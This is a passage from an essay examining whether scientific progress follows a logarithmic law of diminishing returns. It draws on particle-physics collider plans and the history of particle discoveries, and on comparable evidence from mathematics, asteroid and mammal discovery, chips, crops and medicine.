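The proposed successor to the LHC is the Future Circular Collider, with a new ring 90.7 kilometres around. Its first stage, the FCC-ee, would collide electrons with positrons at up to 0.365 TeV. This is a small fraction of the LHC's energy, but electrons have no parts to share their energy among, and their collisions leave much less debris. CERN Courier's *CERN Council updates the European Strategy* (2026) gives the expected yield over 15 years as about 2.7 million Higgs bosons and six trillion Z bosons. The collider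 is meant for precision measurements, which improve faster than logarithmically with more data.

On 22 May 2026 CERN's governing council adopted the FCC-ee as its preferred next project. Its *Resolution on the 2026 Update of the European Strategy for Particle Physics* (2026) describes this as a scientific vision rather than a funding decision, and asks CERN's management to prepare for a decision on the project by 2028. If approved, the FCC-ee could have its first beams between about 2046 and 2048, five to seven years after the LHC stops. The fallback is a reduced version with a lower-powered accelerating system, two experiments instead of four and no top-quark run, which would cost about 15 percent less.

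Swissinfo's *Un anillo para descifrar el cosmos* puts the cost at about 15 billion Swiss francs, or nearly $19 billion. In 2015 Shiltsev's formula gave $10.9 billion, plus or minus $3 billion, for a very similar machine. American prices have risen by roughly 40 percent since 2014, and if his range is adjusted for that, the current figure is already near the top of it. CERN's planners also count staff costs separately, so the formula's estimate was probably too low.

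CERN has not yet secured the money for the FCC. The Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *CERN* (2026) reports that CERN's director-general, Mark Thomson, has been visiting European capitals to seek support, and that Germany, CERN's largest funder, has previously doubted whether the project is affordable. France held a four-month public debate on the project, which Boudoul, Vacavant and Sarazin reviewed in November in *Projet FCC du CERN* (2026).

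A new energy record would come only with the second stage. *Comparative evaluation of future collider options* (Arduini, Benedikt and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan for CERN in which the electron machine runs for about 15 years, then the FCC-hh replaces it in the same tunnel and starts colliding protons in the mid-2070s. The FCC-hh needs magnets of 14 tesla, against 8.3 in the LHC, and a ring 3.4 times as long as the LHC's. The energy of a proton ring is proportional to magnetic field times radius, so these two changes account for nearly all of the sixfold increase. CERN has reused a tunnel in this way before. It began building the LHC's tunnel in 1983 for the electron–positron collider LEP, according to Superinteressante's *Comitê oficializa planos de construir o maior acelerador de partículas do mundo*.

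Rival designs are cheaper, less capable or less mature. The main alternatives at CERN are two linear electron–positron colliders. A 0.55 TeV version of the Compact Linear Collider (CLIC) would cost about 60 percent as much as the FCC-ee, and a 1.5 TeV version would cost about the same. The Linear Collider Facility would reach 0.55 TeV for about the cost of the FCC-ee. Two further proposals would reuse the LHC's tunnel for much less money, but the Council doesn't consider either a flagship on its own. In Japan, the International Linear Collider has made little progress towards construction. China left its 100-kilometre electron–positron ring out of the national plan for 2026 to 2030. According to BGR's *China Stopped Production On The World's Largest Particle Accelerator*, the ring would cost an estimated $5.1 billion, and its physicists intend to apply again in 2030 or join the European project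 if that goes ahead first.

A muon collider could change the relation between energy and cost more than any of these. Muons are about 200 times as heavy as electrons, so they lose far less energy in a ring, and unlike protons they put all their energy into the collision. *The muon collider* (2026) projects that a 10 TeV machine would need about 300 megawatts, roughly half as much as a 100 TeV proton collider with comparable physics reach. Shiltsev's formula gives $13 billion for a 6 TeV muon collider and $23.5 billion for a 3 TeV CLIC, so the muon collider would cost about a quarter as much per TeV.

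A muon collider is hard to build because muons at rest decay within microseconds. Engineers would have to gather them, squeeze them into a narrow beam and accelerate them before too many decay. Nobody has yet demonstrated the full squeezing process, known as six-dimensional cooling. Supporters hope to test it in the 2030s and run a first collider around the middle of the century, but Arduini and colleagues judge the design too immature for a detailed timetable.

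### Why it takes decades

Money explains only part of the delay. Building any of the three leading electron–positron designs at CERN would take 10,000 to 15,000 person-years of staff time, not counting contractors. The heaviest installation work can't start until the LHC programme is nearly over, because the laboratory needs the same people for both.

Accelerator builders have a rule, named after the physicist Katsunobu Oide, that one expert can sensibly spend $1 million a year. In 2014 Shiltsev put the world's supply of accelerator physicists and experienced engineers at no more than 1,500. At that rate, a $10 billion machine would occupy all of them for nearly seven years, and a $30 billion machine for twenty. The limit isn't rigid. The design for the International Linear Collider assumed about 1,600 trained people of all kinds over eight years, each handling $0.6 million a year, and the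 field can train more. But training takes time, and hiring more people to analyse collisions would not help, because the shortage is of people who can build accelerators.

Other steps must happen in order. Magnet developers must show that a design works before a factory can make thousands of copies, and nobody can install them until the tunnel exists. Shiltsev notes that even then, a frontier collider often needs three to seven years of running to reach its design luminosity. Arduini and colleagues estimate that if CERN skipped the electron stage and only technical constraints set the pace, the FCC-hh could start in the mid-2050s. That would be about twenty years earlier than planned, but some forty years after the study of the machine began in 2014.

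## Particle-physics discoveries against people and money

The 2013 remark was about the progress of a whole field, so testing it requires a record of the people and money put into particle physics and a record of its discoveries. Nobody seems to have published a curve fitted to both records. Each record exists in several versions, all of which can be misleading.

### People, papers and francs

INSPIRE, the field's database of papers, is the obvious source for counting researchers. Strumia and Torre (2018), in *Biblioranking fundamental physics*, found that it held about a million papers and 100,000 authors, with systematic coverage from about 1970. The number of papers per year had grown by 5 percent annually, and the average number of authors per paper had risen from a few to tens. Experimental papers account for nearly all of the increase in authors per paper, since theory papers still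 have two or three authors.

Everyone in a large collaboration signs nearly all of its papers, whatever they did that year, so a list of thousands of authors doesn't show what any one of them works on. *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (2023), a study of physicists' careers, therefore leaves out purely experimental papers.

*Taking Census of Physics* (Battiston, Musciotto and colleagues, 2019) used a different database and counted about 33,000 particle physicists with at least five physics papers between 1985 and 2015. Only 34 percent worked exclusively in particle physics, so the full-time equivalent must be smaller. The number of newcomers jumps in 2010, when ATLAS and CMS published their first papers. Many of these people had presumably been building the detectors for years, but the census counts them only from their first paper.

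CERN counts its users, the visiting researchers registered to work there. Europhysics News (2023) reports nearly 12,000 users, about a third of them from institutes outside the member states. An official evaluation by STFC (2022), the British funding council for the field, puts the CERN community at more than 13,000, but that includes nuclear physicists, astrophysicists and engineers. A registered user may work on an experiment all year or for only a few weeks. When the Tevatron closed in 2011, many of its physicists moved to the LHC, which raised CERN's total without adding anyone to the field.

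Collaboration sizes are steadier. *Particle physics facing a pandemic* (Kardos, Moch and Rodrigo, 2021) puts ATLAS at about 3,000 authors and CMS at about 2,500, and describes both numbers as constant since 2009. These figures are useful for testing a logarithmic model under constant effort, but they cover only two experiments.

Money has the advantage of being comparable across years, at least after an adjustment for inflation. CERN (2023) lists contributions of 1,230 million Swiss francs for that year, including 1,198 million from member states. CERN's national shares for 2026 imply about 1,232 million from members, which is 3 percent more in three years, and part of the increase comes from countries such as Estonia that have since become full members. Contributions follow a cost index, which added only 0.27 percent in 2018, according to CERN's *Final Budget of the Organization* (2017).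 CERN's revised plan for 2011 to 2015 cut spending by a total of 343 million francs. CERN's real income has therefore probably been close to flat since the LHC began running.

That budget leaves out most visiting physicists' salaries, which their universities pay, and much of the cost of the detectors. It also includes spending on some nuclear physics. National figures can also mislead because of exchange rates. Britain contributed £144 million a year at the time of the STFC evaluation, but it owes the money in francs, so a fall in the pound looks like an increase in British effort.

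### Seventeen particles and some other yardsticks

J. J. Thomson identified the electron in 1897. The photon is harder to date, because Einstein proposed it in 1905 but most physicists accepted it only after Arthur Compton's X-ray experiments of 1923. The muon followed in 1936, the electron neutrino in 1956 and the muon neutrino in 1962. In 1968 experimenters at Stanford found hard, point-like objects inside the proton, now known to be up and down quarks, and historians usually give the strange quark the same date. Later discoveries were the charm quark (1974), the tau lepton (1975), the bottom quark (1977), the gluon (1979), the W and Z bosons (1983), the top quark (1995), the tau neutrino (2000) and the Higgs boson (2012).

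Physicists found eleven of the seventeen between 1956 and 1983, and three in the 43 years since. The teams grew enormously in the meantime. Two people published the discovery of the muon, five signed the paper on the electron neutrino and seven the one on the muon neutrino. More than a hundred signed the first report of the W boson, and ATLAS and CMS together had about 5,500 authors when they found the Higgs boson. (This exaggerates the price of the Higgs boson, since the same people and detectors also produced hundreds of other results.)

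The list looks tidy because physicists drew it up afterwards. In 1960 it would have included the proton, the neutron, the pions, the kaons and a growing number of other hadrons, all of which then counted as elementary. The quark model of 1964 explained them as combinations of three kinds of quark, a major advance that made the list of elementary particles much shorter.

Progress looks better if new hadrons count as discoveries. The LHC experiments had found 59 by March 2021, or about six a year, with no obvious slowdown. But most physicists would value the Higgs boson more than all 59, because these hadrons are new arrangements of known quarks.

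Precision is a third measure of progress. The muon behaves like a tiny magnet, and its strength differs slightly from the simplest theory's prediction. Experimenters at CERN measured the difference to 0.4 percent in 1962 and to 7.3 parts per million in 1979. A Brookhaven experiment reached 0.54 parts per million in 2006, and Fermilab reached 0.127 in 2025. Precision therefore improved by 2.8 decimal places in the first 17 years and by 1.8 in the next 46. If progress were logarithmic and effort grew exponentially, the pace would have been steady. Progress by this measure was therefore slower than logarithmic, although nobody knows how fast effort on this quantity grew.

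Paper counts are the easiest measure of output to collect and probably the worst. Battiston and colleagues found that the average particle physicist co-authored ten times as many papers a year in 2015 as in 1985. Team sizes grew even faster, so when each paper is divided among its authors, the number of papers per physicist fell. Citations per physicist, divided in the same way, stayed about level. *The Link Between Large Scientific Collaboration and Productivity* (2024) finds the same inflation among LHC scientists, who publish more papers a year the more co-authors they have.

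Dong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Allometric Scaling in Scientific Fields*, compared 851 subfields of physics and found that the number of papers grows as the number of authors to the power 1.04, so a subfield with twice as many authors produces slightly more than twice as many papers. Storage rings and colliders, with almost 18 authors per article, produce far fewer papers than this relation predicts. The relation isn't logarithmic, but it describes papers, which people can keep writing without making discoveries. In December 2015, ATLAS and CMS reported a small excess of photon pairs that might have been a new particle of 0.75 TeV. The excess disappeared when more data came in, but Kardos and his co-authors found that it had left a peak in the number of theoretical papers for 2016.

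### Asking the physicists

Expert judgement avoids some of these problems. In November 2018 the software entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the physicist Michael Nielsen published an article in The Atlantic, *Science Is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck*, based on a survey of scientists. They asked each scientist to compare pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries from their own field and pick the more important one. A physicist might compare the discovery of the neutron with that of the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. According to details quoted in Nanopolitan (2018), an academic blog, 93 physicists from highly ranked departments judged 1,370 pairs, and each discovery was counted in the decade in which scientists made it, regardless of when it won the prize.

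Collison and Nielsen then calculated how often each decade's discoveries beat those of other decades. In *Science is getting harder*, Clancy describes the results for physics as peaking from the 1910s to the 1930s, when physicists developed quantum mechanics, and broadly declining since. Chemists and medical scientists preferred discoveries from the second half of the twentieth century to those from the first.

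Under a logarithmic law, exponentially growing effort gives steady progress, so a decline in the importance of discoveries would mean that physics did worse than that. Clancy argues that discoveries may be getting harder to make even in chemistry and medicine, where ratings show no obvious trend within the second half of the twentieth century. The number of papers and scientists rose substantially between 1950 and 1980, and the best discovery from a larger pool ought to be more important.

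The Wolf Report's *Is science stagnant, a rant* fiercely criticises the survey. It says that Collison and Nielsen approached about 1,000 physicists, so fewer than one in ten replied, and that few pairs can have come up twice. It also complains that they didn't retest their respondents to see whether their answers were consistent. The low response rate is a real weakness. The shortage of repeated pairs matters less, because the results are averages over decades. If the judgements were spread evenly over nine decades, about 300 involved each decade, which gives a random error of around 3 percentage points. The lack of a repeat test is harder to excuse, since running one would have taken few resources.

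Hindsight is a bigger problem. Physicists learn quantum mechanics as undergraduates and use it every day, so it has had a century to become indispensable. Nobody can yet say how important a discovery from 1985 will look in 2085. Another problem is that a ranking gives only an order. If physicists rank the discoveries of the 1920s above those of the 1970s, they might think them slightly more important or a hundred times more important, and the shape of the curve depends on which.

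Nobel Prizes are also an uneven sample of physics. Physics World's *Do citations take the shine off the Nobel prize* reports a study by Gingras and Wallace, who ranked physicists by citations each year. Before 1945, laureates were among the most cited physicists at about the time they won. Their ranking has steadily declined since then, perhaps because physics has grown too large for one prize a year to cover.

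In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018), Collison and Nielsen say they stopped at 1990 because only three later discoveries had won a Nobel Prize. They thought this alone was suggestive, and UnHerd (2018) repeated the figure as a sign of trouble in physics. The figure seems too low. By 2018 the physics prize had gone to at least five discoveries made after 1990: Bose–Einstein condensation in a gas (1995), the accelerating expansion of the universe (1998), neutrino oscillations (1998), graphene (2004) and gravitational waves (2015).

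Prizes arrive later than they used to. Clancy calculates that before the 1970s, about 90 percent of the papers behind the science prizes were less than twenty years old at the time of the award, compared with about 50 percent by 2015. This could mean that recent work is weaker, or that the committees are working through a backlog. The astrophysicist Martin Rees rejected the pessimistic interpretation (National Geographic, 2014). Clancy doubts the backlog explanation because the committees still reward recent work quickly when they think it is important enough.

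All this concerns physics in general, and most physics prizes go to other branches. The closest thing to an expert ranking within particle physics dates from the early 1980s, when Ben Martin and John Irvine of the University of Sussex compared the world's accelerator laboratories using citations, counts of highly cited papers and interviews with physicists. Two of the machines, CERN's Proton Synchrotron and Brookhaven's Alternating Gradient Synchrotron, had similar energies and started within a year of each other. Brookhaven came out well ahead on major discoveries. Its experimenters found the muon neutrino, a slight asymmetry between matter and antimatter, and (at the same time as a group at Stanford) the charm quark, all of which won Nobel Prizes. The outstanding discovery at CERN's machine was the neutral current, an effect of the Z boson that physicists detected ten years before they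 could produce the boson itself.

Two laboratories with nearly the same equipment can evidently differ by a large factor in how much they find. Any curve for the whole field averages over a lot of variation in luck and judgement, and seventeen particles is a small sample.

### Three curves through seventeen points

This is a rough exercise, and a different choice of series could change the answer. The output is the number of Standard Model particles discovered by a given year. The effort is an index that starts at 1 in 1900 and grows by 5 percent a year, the rate Strumia and Torre found for papers after 1970. Extending that rate back to 1900 is an assumption, though Rescher gives the same rate for the scientific literature as a whole. Papers are also an awkward measure of effort, but less so because Dong and colleagues found that the number of papers is nearly proportional to the number of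 authors. The last three columns give the best fit of each kind of curve.

| Year | Cumulative effort | Particles found | Logarithmic | Power law | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1 | 1 | −1.0 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| 1925 | 3.4 | 2 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 1950 | 11 | 3 | 6.3 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| 1975 | 39 | 10 | 10.0 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| 2000 | 132 | 16 | 13.7 | 12.5 | 14.9 |
| 2025 | 445 | 17 | 17.4 | 19.0 | 17.8 |

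Effort grows by a factor of 3.4 from each row to the next, so under a logarithmic law each row should add the same number of particles. The actual additions are 1, 1, 7, 6 and 1. The logarithmic curve starts at a negative number of particles and typically misses by about two. The power law, with an exponent of 0.35, fits slightly worse. The saturating curve typically misses by less than one particle and levels off at about 19.

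The saturating curve does well because exponential growth in effort turns it into an S. While effort is small compared with what it takes to find half the list, discoveries rise almost in proportion to effort, so they speed up. Later they slow down as the list runs out. Other researchers had fitted the same S-shape to discoveries of chemical elements and mammals. The three fits rank in the same order if effort grew at any steady rate from 3 to 8 percent a year. Moving the tau lepton and the tau neutrino, which fall close to the dividing dates, into the following periods changes the additions to 1, 1, 6, 6 and 2, which still gives an S.

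The data from 1950 to 2000 alone fit a logarithmic law very well, with steps of 7 and 6. Extended to 2025, that law predicts 22 or 23 particles.

The table shows that the best-known measure of the field's output doesn't follow a logarithm over the whole century, but it can't show that particle physics has run out of things to find. A list of the particles in a finished theory has a built-in ceiling, which gives a curve with a ceiling an unfair advantage. The fitted limit of 19 shouldn't be taken as a forecast of two more particles either. Each curve has two free constants and is fitted to only six points, which aren't independent because each total includes the one before.

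### When the number of people stays the same

ATLAS and CMS come closest to constant yearly effort. For constant effort, the cumulative logarithmic law predicts that yearly output falls in inverse proportion to time.

The prediction fails when output is measured in papers. Kardos and colleagues found that the two experiments' output rose sharply in 2011 and 2012, once they had real collisions to analyse, then held steady through the long shutdown that followed and began to fall only after 2019. If time is counted from 2009, the law implies a 70 percent drop between the third year and the tenth. The decline after 2019 coincided with the pandemic, although Kardos and colleagues attribute it to the experimenters having already analysed a growing share of their data. The pandemic hardly reduced publication in the rest of the field.

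Mass reach behaves more as the law predicts. ATLAS's lower limit on the mass of a Z′ rose from 4.5 TeV in 2017 to 5.1 TeV in 2019 and 5.5 TeV in 2026, so the average yearly gain fell from 0.3 TeV to less than 0.06 TeV. The later gain was about 20 percent of the earlier one, whereas a logarithmic law predicts about 40 percent if time is counted from 2015, when collisions at 13 TeV began. The collider was shut for upgrades for more than three years between 2019 and 2026, which probably explains most of the difference.

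CERN's flat budget is a less useful test, because the laboratory has discovered only one elementary particle since the LHC started, and a formula for a yearly rate can't be tested on a single event. Spending can also precede results by many years. Some of CERN's current budget pays for magnets for the upgraded LHC, and the physicists who use them will publish in the 2030s.

### Has the field stalled?

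The best-known critics of particle physics blame how physicists choose and judge theories, rather than a law of diminishing returns. Lee Smolin, a theorist who worked on rivals to string theory, argued in *The Trouble with Physics* (2006) that fundamental theory had made no advance since the 1970s comparable to earlier ones. He put much of the blame on string theory's dominance in hiring and funding. In *Lost in Math* (2018), the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argued that theorists' sense of beauty had persuaded them that the LHC would find particles beyond the Higgs boson. It didn't, and she has since opposed building a larger collider on similar grounds.

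Sidelmann and Grimstrup (2025), in *Competition and survival in modern academia*, tried to support this complaint with data. They traced the careers of 30,149 theorists and found that nearly all those who started before the 1980s were still publishing more than a decade later. By the 2010s the proportion was half or less. They point out that the largest research communities still work on supersymmetry (1971), string theory (1974), loop quantum gravity (1986) and AdS/CFT, a correspondence between two kinds of theory (1997). They suspect that young theorists have adapted to competition by avoiding radical ideas.

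The career figures don't establish the suspicion. Universities have trained new physicists faster than they have created permanent posts, which would shorten careers whether or not the physicists who stayed were timid. Sidelmann and Grimstrup themselves mention another possible explanation, the lack of experimental data that contradict the Standard Model. Physicists in 1900 had several results that contradicted the theories of their time, and the burst of new ideas came after them. There are far fewer people outside the big theoretical programmes, but they have had the same forty years, and none has yet produced a rival theory that experiments confirm.

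Defenders of the field usually start with neutrinos. In 1998 the Super-Kamiokande experiment in Japan showed that neutrinos change from one type to another in flight, which they can do only if they have mass. In the original Standard Model they had none. This is arguably the most important particle-physics result of the past forty years, because it showed that the theory was incomplete, but it adds nothing to a count of particles. Measurements of the Higgs boson since 2012 don't add to the count either. ATLAS and CMS have measured how strongly it interacts with the W and Z bosons and with the heaviest quarks and leptons, and found that the strength grows with the particle's mass, as the theory requires. Before these measurements, the idea that one field gives all these particles their mass was a well-supported guess.

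They also say that a search that finds nothing is still a result. This is true, but how informative it is depends on what physicists expected. Information theory measures surprise in bits. If physicists thought there was an even chance of a new particle in some range of masses, ruling it out gives one bit of information, as much as a coin toss. If they thought the chance was 5 percent, it gives 0.07 bits. By this measure the first LHC searches were very informative, since many theorists had expected supersymmetric particles to turn up early. Each later search over slightly heavier masses has probably been less informative, because the earlier failures had lowered expectations.

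Kardos and his co-authors found that the number of theory papers rose after each of the LHC's first two runs, and they suggest that the absence of new particles gave theorists more to speculate about.

### What a finished theory looks like

The science journalist John Horgan takes a position between the two camps. In Scientific American's *Does Growing Time Lag for Nobels Portend End of Fundamental Discoveries*, he argues that physics has become a victim of its own success because it has already worked out so much of how the world operates. On this account, discoveries have slowed because physicists finished most of the job, not because theorists are incompetent or money was wasted.

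Finding the last particles on a fixed list can look much like logarithmic progress. The particle count rose from 14 in 1983 to 17 in 2012. Effort growing at 5 percent a year would have doubled twice in that time, which gives about one and a half particles per doubling, at reasonably even intervals. A reader of LessWrong in 2013 could fairly have seen logarithmic progress in that, but the pace was slow because the easier particles had been found first. Physicists had expected all three of the remaining ones, which were harder to find because the top quark and the Higgs boson were heavy and the tau neutrino hardly interacts with anything.

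The two explanations make different predictions about future discoveries. At the rate of 1983 to 2012, physicists would find another particle about every ten years, so by 2026 they are one or two short. The shortfall is not decisive, because discoveries arriving at random at that rate would leave a gap of at least 14 years nearly a quarter of the time. A better reason to doubt the extrapolation is that the theory that predicted the last three particles does not predict an eighteenth.

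*Below the Surface* (Sobkowicz, 2026) separates two explanations for the shortage of breakthroughs across science. Either there is less left to find, or the frontier has become more expensive to reach, which was Rescher's view. In particle physics, dark matter and the masses of neutrinos are good evidence that something is left to find, but not that an affordable collider could find it. Dark matter might not consist of particles that a collider can make.

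Sobkowicz also recalls that Albert Michelson and Lord Kelvin described physics as nearly complete just before relativity and quantum mechanics. Particle physicists later had a similar but smaller surprise. By the end of 1932 they could account for all ordinary matter with protons, neutrons and electrons. Four years later Carl Anderson and Seth Neddermeyer found the muon in cosmic rays, using a cloud chamber and a magnet. The physicist Isidor Rabi is supposed to have asked who ordered it, since no theory had required a heavier copy of the electron.

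## Whether other fields show the same curve

Seventeen particles are too few to determine the shape of a curve, and particle physics is unusual in depending on a handful of giant machines. Researchers have measured progress in other fields over longer periods and with more data. They found that progress followed a logarithm in some cases and a power law in others, and that at least one search ended in 1880.

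### Mathematics, which needs no instruments

The most direct test of Rescher's law covers mathematics and physics in the nineteenth century. *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* measures effort by the number of people working in each field and output by the number of first-rate contributors. The logarithm fits once a field is mature, but a square root fits better in the early phases. If the number of people grows from 100 to 10,000, the number of first-rate contributors grows tenfold under a square-root law but only doubles under a simple logarithmic one.

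Mathematics and physics showed the same pattern. Rescher attributed it to the rising cost of instruments, but that explanation fits mathematics poorly because nineteenth-century mathematicians hardly used any. If the pattern is real in both fields, its cause is probably something they share, such as researchers solving the easy problems first or hindering one another.

The fit is also looser than one would expect of a law. Wagner-Döbler found that the return on extra manpower fluctuated strongly, and took this as a sign that science progresses in cycles. A study of one or two decades could easily fall within an upswing.

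Nineteenth-century mathematics shows no diminishing returns if progress is measured by the number of new formulas, theorems and axioms, which grew at least in proportion to the effort. The logarithm appears only in the count of leading people, which is a weak proxy for discoveries because a mathematician who proved five great theorems counts once. Such a list, like Rescher's encyclopedias, may also stay a manageable length however much researchers achieve.

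### Smaller asteroids and heavier elements

In *Quantifying the Ease of Scientific Discovery*, Arbesman (2009) used size as a rough measure of how hard asteroids, mammals and chemical elements were to discover. Large asteroids and mammals are easier to find than small ones, while heavy elements are harder to find than light ones because they are rarer and less stable. He averaged the size of each year's discoveries and fitted an exponential curve to the averages.

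| Discoveries | Period | Fitted trend in size | Variation explained | Pace of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | 1802–2008 | Diameter halves every 28 years | 93% | Roughly exponential growth |
| Mammals | 1760–2003 | Weight halves every 27 years | 31% | About 250 per decade |
| Elements | 1669–2006 | Atomic weight doubles every 93 years | 35% | About 4 per decade |

The trends for asteroids and mammals look alike only because of the units. Weight is proportional to the cube of diameter, so the weight of a typical newly discovered asteroid halved about every nine years.

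Arbesman plotted everything by year and had no data on effort. If the number of chemists and zoologists grew exponentially, as the number of scientists in general did, then the steady pace of discovery for elements and mammals means that returns to effort were logarithmic. Asteroid discoveries grew exponentially, so they fit a power law better. Cotton-Barratt's model suggests that this is because small asteroids vastly outnumber large ones, so each step up in difficulty gives astronomers many more objects to find, whereas it gives chemists only a few more elements.

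Arbesman also proposed a formula for yearly discoveries that multiplies an S-shaped curve for scientific effort by a declining curve for ease of discovery. It fits the mammal data well, but he fitted it to the total number of species found instead of the yearly number. Used that way, the formula predicts that the total will eventually shrink, which is impossible, so the good fit is little evidence for the theory.

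His example of an exhausted field is the search for major organs in the human body. The last to be found were the parathyroid glands, which Ivar Sandström discovered in 1880.

### Chips, crops and medicines

The most influential measurements come from economics. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017; final version in the *American Economic Review*, 2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues asked whether a constant research effort can keep a technology growing exponentially. They defined research productivity as a technology's percentage growth per year divided by the number of researchers working on it. To count researchers, they divided research spending by the average income of male university graduates, so money spent on equipment counts as the people it could have hired.

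The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35 percent a year between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18. Other ways of deciding which spending counts give factors from 8 to 26. (Counting only Intel gives 347, but in 1971 Intel did just 0.4 percent of the industry's research.)

To compare fields, they used a formula from growth theory:

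growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × S

A is the level of the technology, S is the effort per year and α is a constant. β measures how quickly research gets harder as the technology improves. If β is zero, constant effort is enough for exponential growth. If it is positive, adding up the effort over a long period gives

A ∝ E^(1/β)

where E is cumulative effort. This is a power law, so returns are logarithmic only if progress is measured in doublings of A. The table shows what the 2017 estimates of β imply. The crop figures count only research on seeds.

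| Measure of output | β | Exponent, 1/β | Effect of doubling cumulative effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 0.2 | 5 | × 32 |
| Sales of listed companies | 1.1 | 0.91 | × 1.9 |
| Cotton yield | 2.5 | 0.40 | × 1.32 |
| Productivity of the US economy | 3.4 | 0.29 | × 1.23 |
| Soybean yield | 6.3 | 0.16 | × 1.12 |
| Wheat yield | 6.8 | 0.15 | × 1.11 |
| Corn yield | 7.2 | 0.14 | × 1.10 |

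Chips have the weakest diminishing returns in the table, although research productivity fell faster there than in the economy as a whole. It fell so fast because the industry rapidly expanded its research, and this expansion did increase transistor counts.

The crop estimates are sensitive to which research is counted. When Bloom and colleagues added research on pesticides and herbicides, β for corn dropped from 7.2 to 4.5, and research productivity for cotton rose by 1.3 percent a year instead of falling. Yields of the four crops also only about doubled between 1960 and 2015, which is too small a range to distinguish a power law from a logarithm.

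Medicine gives the best case for a logarithm in the level itself. From 1970 to 2015, the number of new drugs approved each year in the United States showed little trend while research effort rose ninefold, which fits the logarithmic law. But approvals rose toward the end of the period, so research productivity was down 11-fold in 2007 but only fivefold by 2014.

Life expectancy has also risen in a straight line. In *Pushing the complexity barrier*, Gros (2012) finds that women's life expectancy in each year's longest-lived country has risen by 2.4 years per decade for about 170 years. Because health spending has grown roughly exponentially, he concludes that progress is proportional to the logarithm of resources. His evidence for that growth covers only the last half century or so, and most health spending pays for treatment, not research. Simple hygiene produced the early gains, so nobody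 knows how life expectancy would vary with research effort alone.

Individual diseases don't follow such a smooth path. Bloom and colleagues estimated the years of life saved by progress against cancer and compared them with the number of published clinical trials. The yield per trial rose until the mid-1980s, then fell from more than eight years of life per 100,000 people to just over one by 2006. Between 1975 and 2006, it fell only about fivefold. The young fields in Wagner-Döbler's data also did better than the logarithmic model predicts.

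Weather forecasting shows that the unit of effort can matter as much as the unit of output. Gros used German forecasts up to 2011 and assumed that computing power doubled every 18 months. The error in one-day forecasts halved about every ten years, during which computing power grew a hundredfold. For seven-day forecasts, halving the error takes about 40 years and a hundred million times the computing power. These are power laws with exponents of 0.15 and about 0.04, and the true exponents are probably lower, since better models and more observations also helped. But computing got cheaper at nearly the same pace. A weather service on a flat budget could buy exponentially more of it, so these low returns might look excellent if effort were measured in euros instead of calculations.

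### Harder ideas or weaker markets

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the working paper, accepts that progress is getting harder by this measure but asks why percentage growth should be the benchmark. For chips, measuring absolute growth instead reverses the result. The transistor count rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, so each researcher was adding more than 100,000 times as many transistors per year in 2014 as in 1971. Bloom and colleagues partly concede the point, saying a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

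A second worry is that the fields studied may not be representative. Chips and corn have long records because people kept improving them. Studying only such fields leaves out technologies that stalled, which makes progress look easier than it is, and young fields, which makes it look harder. If new fields open as fast as old ones slow down, research as a whole might not be getting harder.

Bloom and colleagues use figures for the whole American economy, which should include the effects of any new field. Research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, but productivity has grown no faster, and research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. FORRT's *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a page that tracks replications, lists a 2020 study that found diminishing returns in China and Germany too. The search for new products could still be as productive as ever if all the extra researchers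 went into improving existing ones, but Bloom and colleagues consider this unlikely in a growing economy.

Their figures for individual companies are less convincing. Research productivity fell in more than 85 percent of the listed companies in their sample, but one of their measures of output was sales growth, which usually slows as a company matures, regardless of how productive its research is.

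The newer criticism is that growth is a poor measure of ideas. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) followed patenting by all American firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research input were rising. Firms whose patenting grew faster still tended to have faster productivity growth, but the part of firms' growth that patents don't account for had declined. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, citing an earlier draft of the paper, reports that the average firm's patents per research dollar had risen by 50 percent since 1977 and its breakthrough patents per dollar had tripled. The magazine concludes that markets have become worse at rewarding innovative firms. On this view, crop yields could stagnate because farmers don't buy the better seeds breeders have developed.

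This explanation doesn't work for chips. The number of transistors on a chip doesn't depend on how many customers buy it, and keeping that number growing at the same rate still took 18 times the effort. Patent counts are also an unreliable measure of ideas, since changes in patent law can raise them without any change in research. Asterisk says that the stock market's valuation of the average patent has fallen, which could mean that markets reward good ideas less or that the ideas are less valuable.

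Others have tried to measure the knowledge inside firms. Kluppel (2022) finds that American firms produce more new knowledge the more they already have, whereas they should produce less if past research uses up opportunities. Research productivity still declined, so something else would have to explain it. Yoshiki Ando, James Bessen and Xiupeng Wang estimate that returns to research in American manufacturing have risen since the late 1970s, but that new knowledge also becomes obsolete sooner. They accept that narrow areas such as chip density get "fished out", in a passage quoted by the Japanese blogger himaginary (2025) in *研究開発の収益の上昇*. They disagree with Bloom and colleagues mostly about the economy as a whole.

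In *The Life Cycle of Ideas*, Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern within economics. They sorted more than 300,000 articles from 1950 to 2020 into 90 topics by their vocabulary. For 62 of these, each topic's share of all articles rose to a single peak and then fell. New combinations of topics appeared at a steady rate, and the total number of articles kept growing. They conclude that ideas get harder to find within each topic but not in economics as a whole.

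The evidence for both halves of that conclusion is indirect. A topic can lose its share because economists lose interest in it, even if many good ideas remain. And a steady number of new combinations per year is what a logarithmic law would give, because the number of authors publishing each year grew by 4.7 percent annually. Measured by the number of articles, which grew by 3.2 percent a year, returns were much better, and Aghion and colleagues think even that figure understates output because authors also publish in journals outside the sample.

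### Papers grow exponentially, knowledge in a straight line

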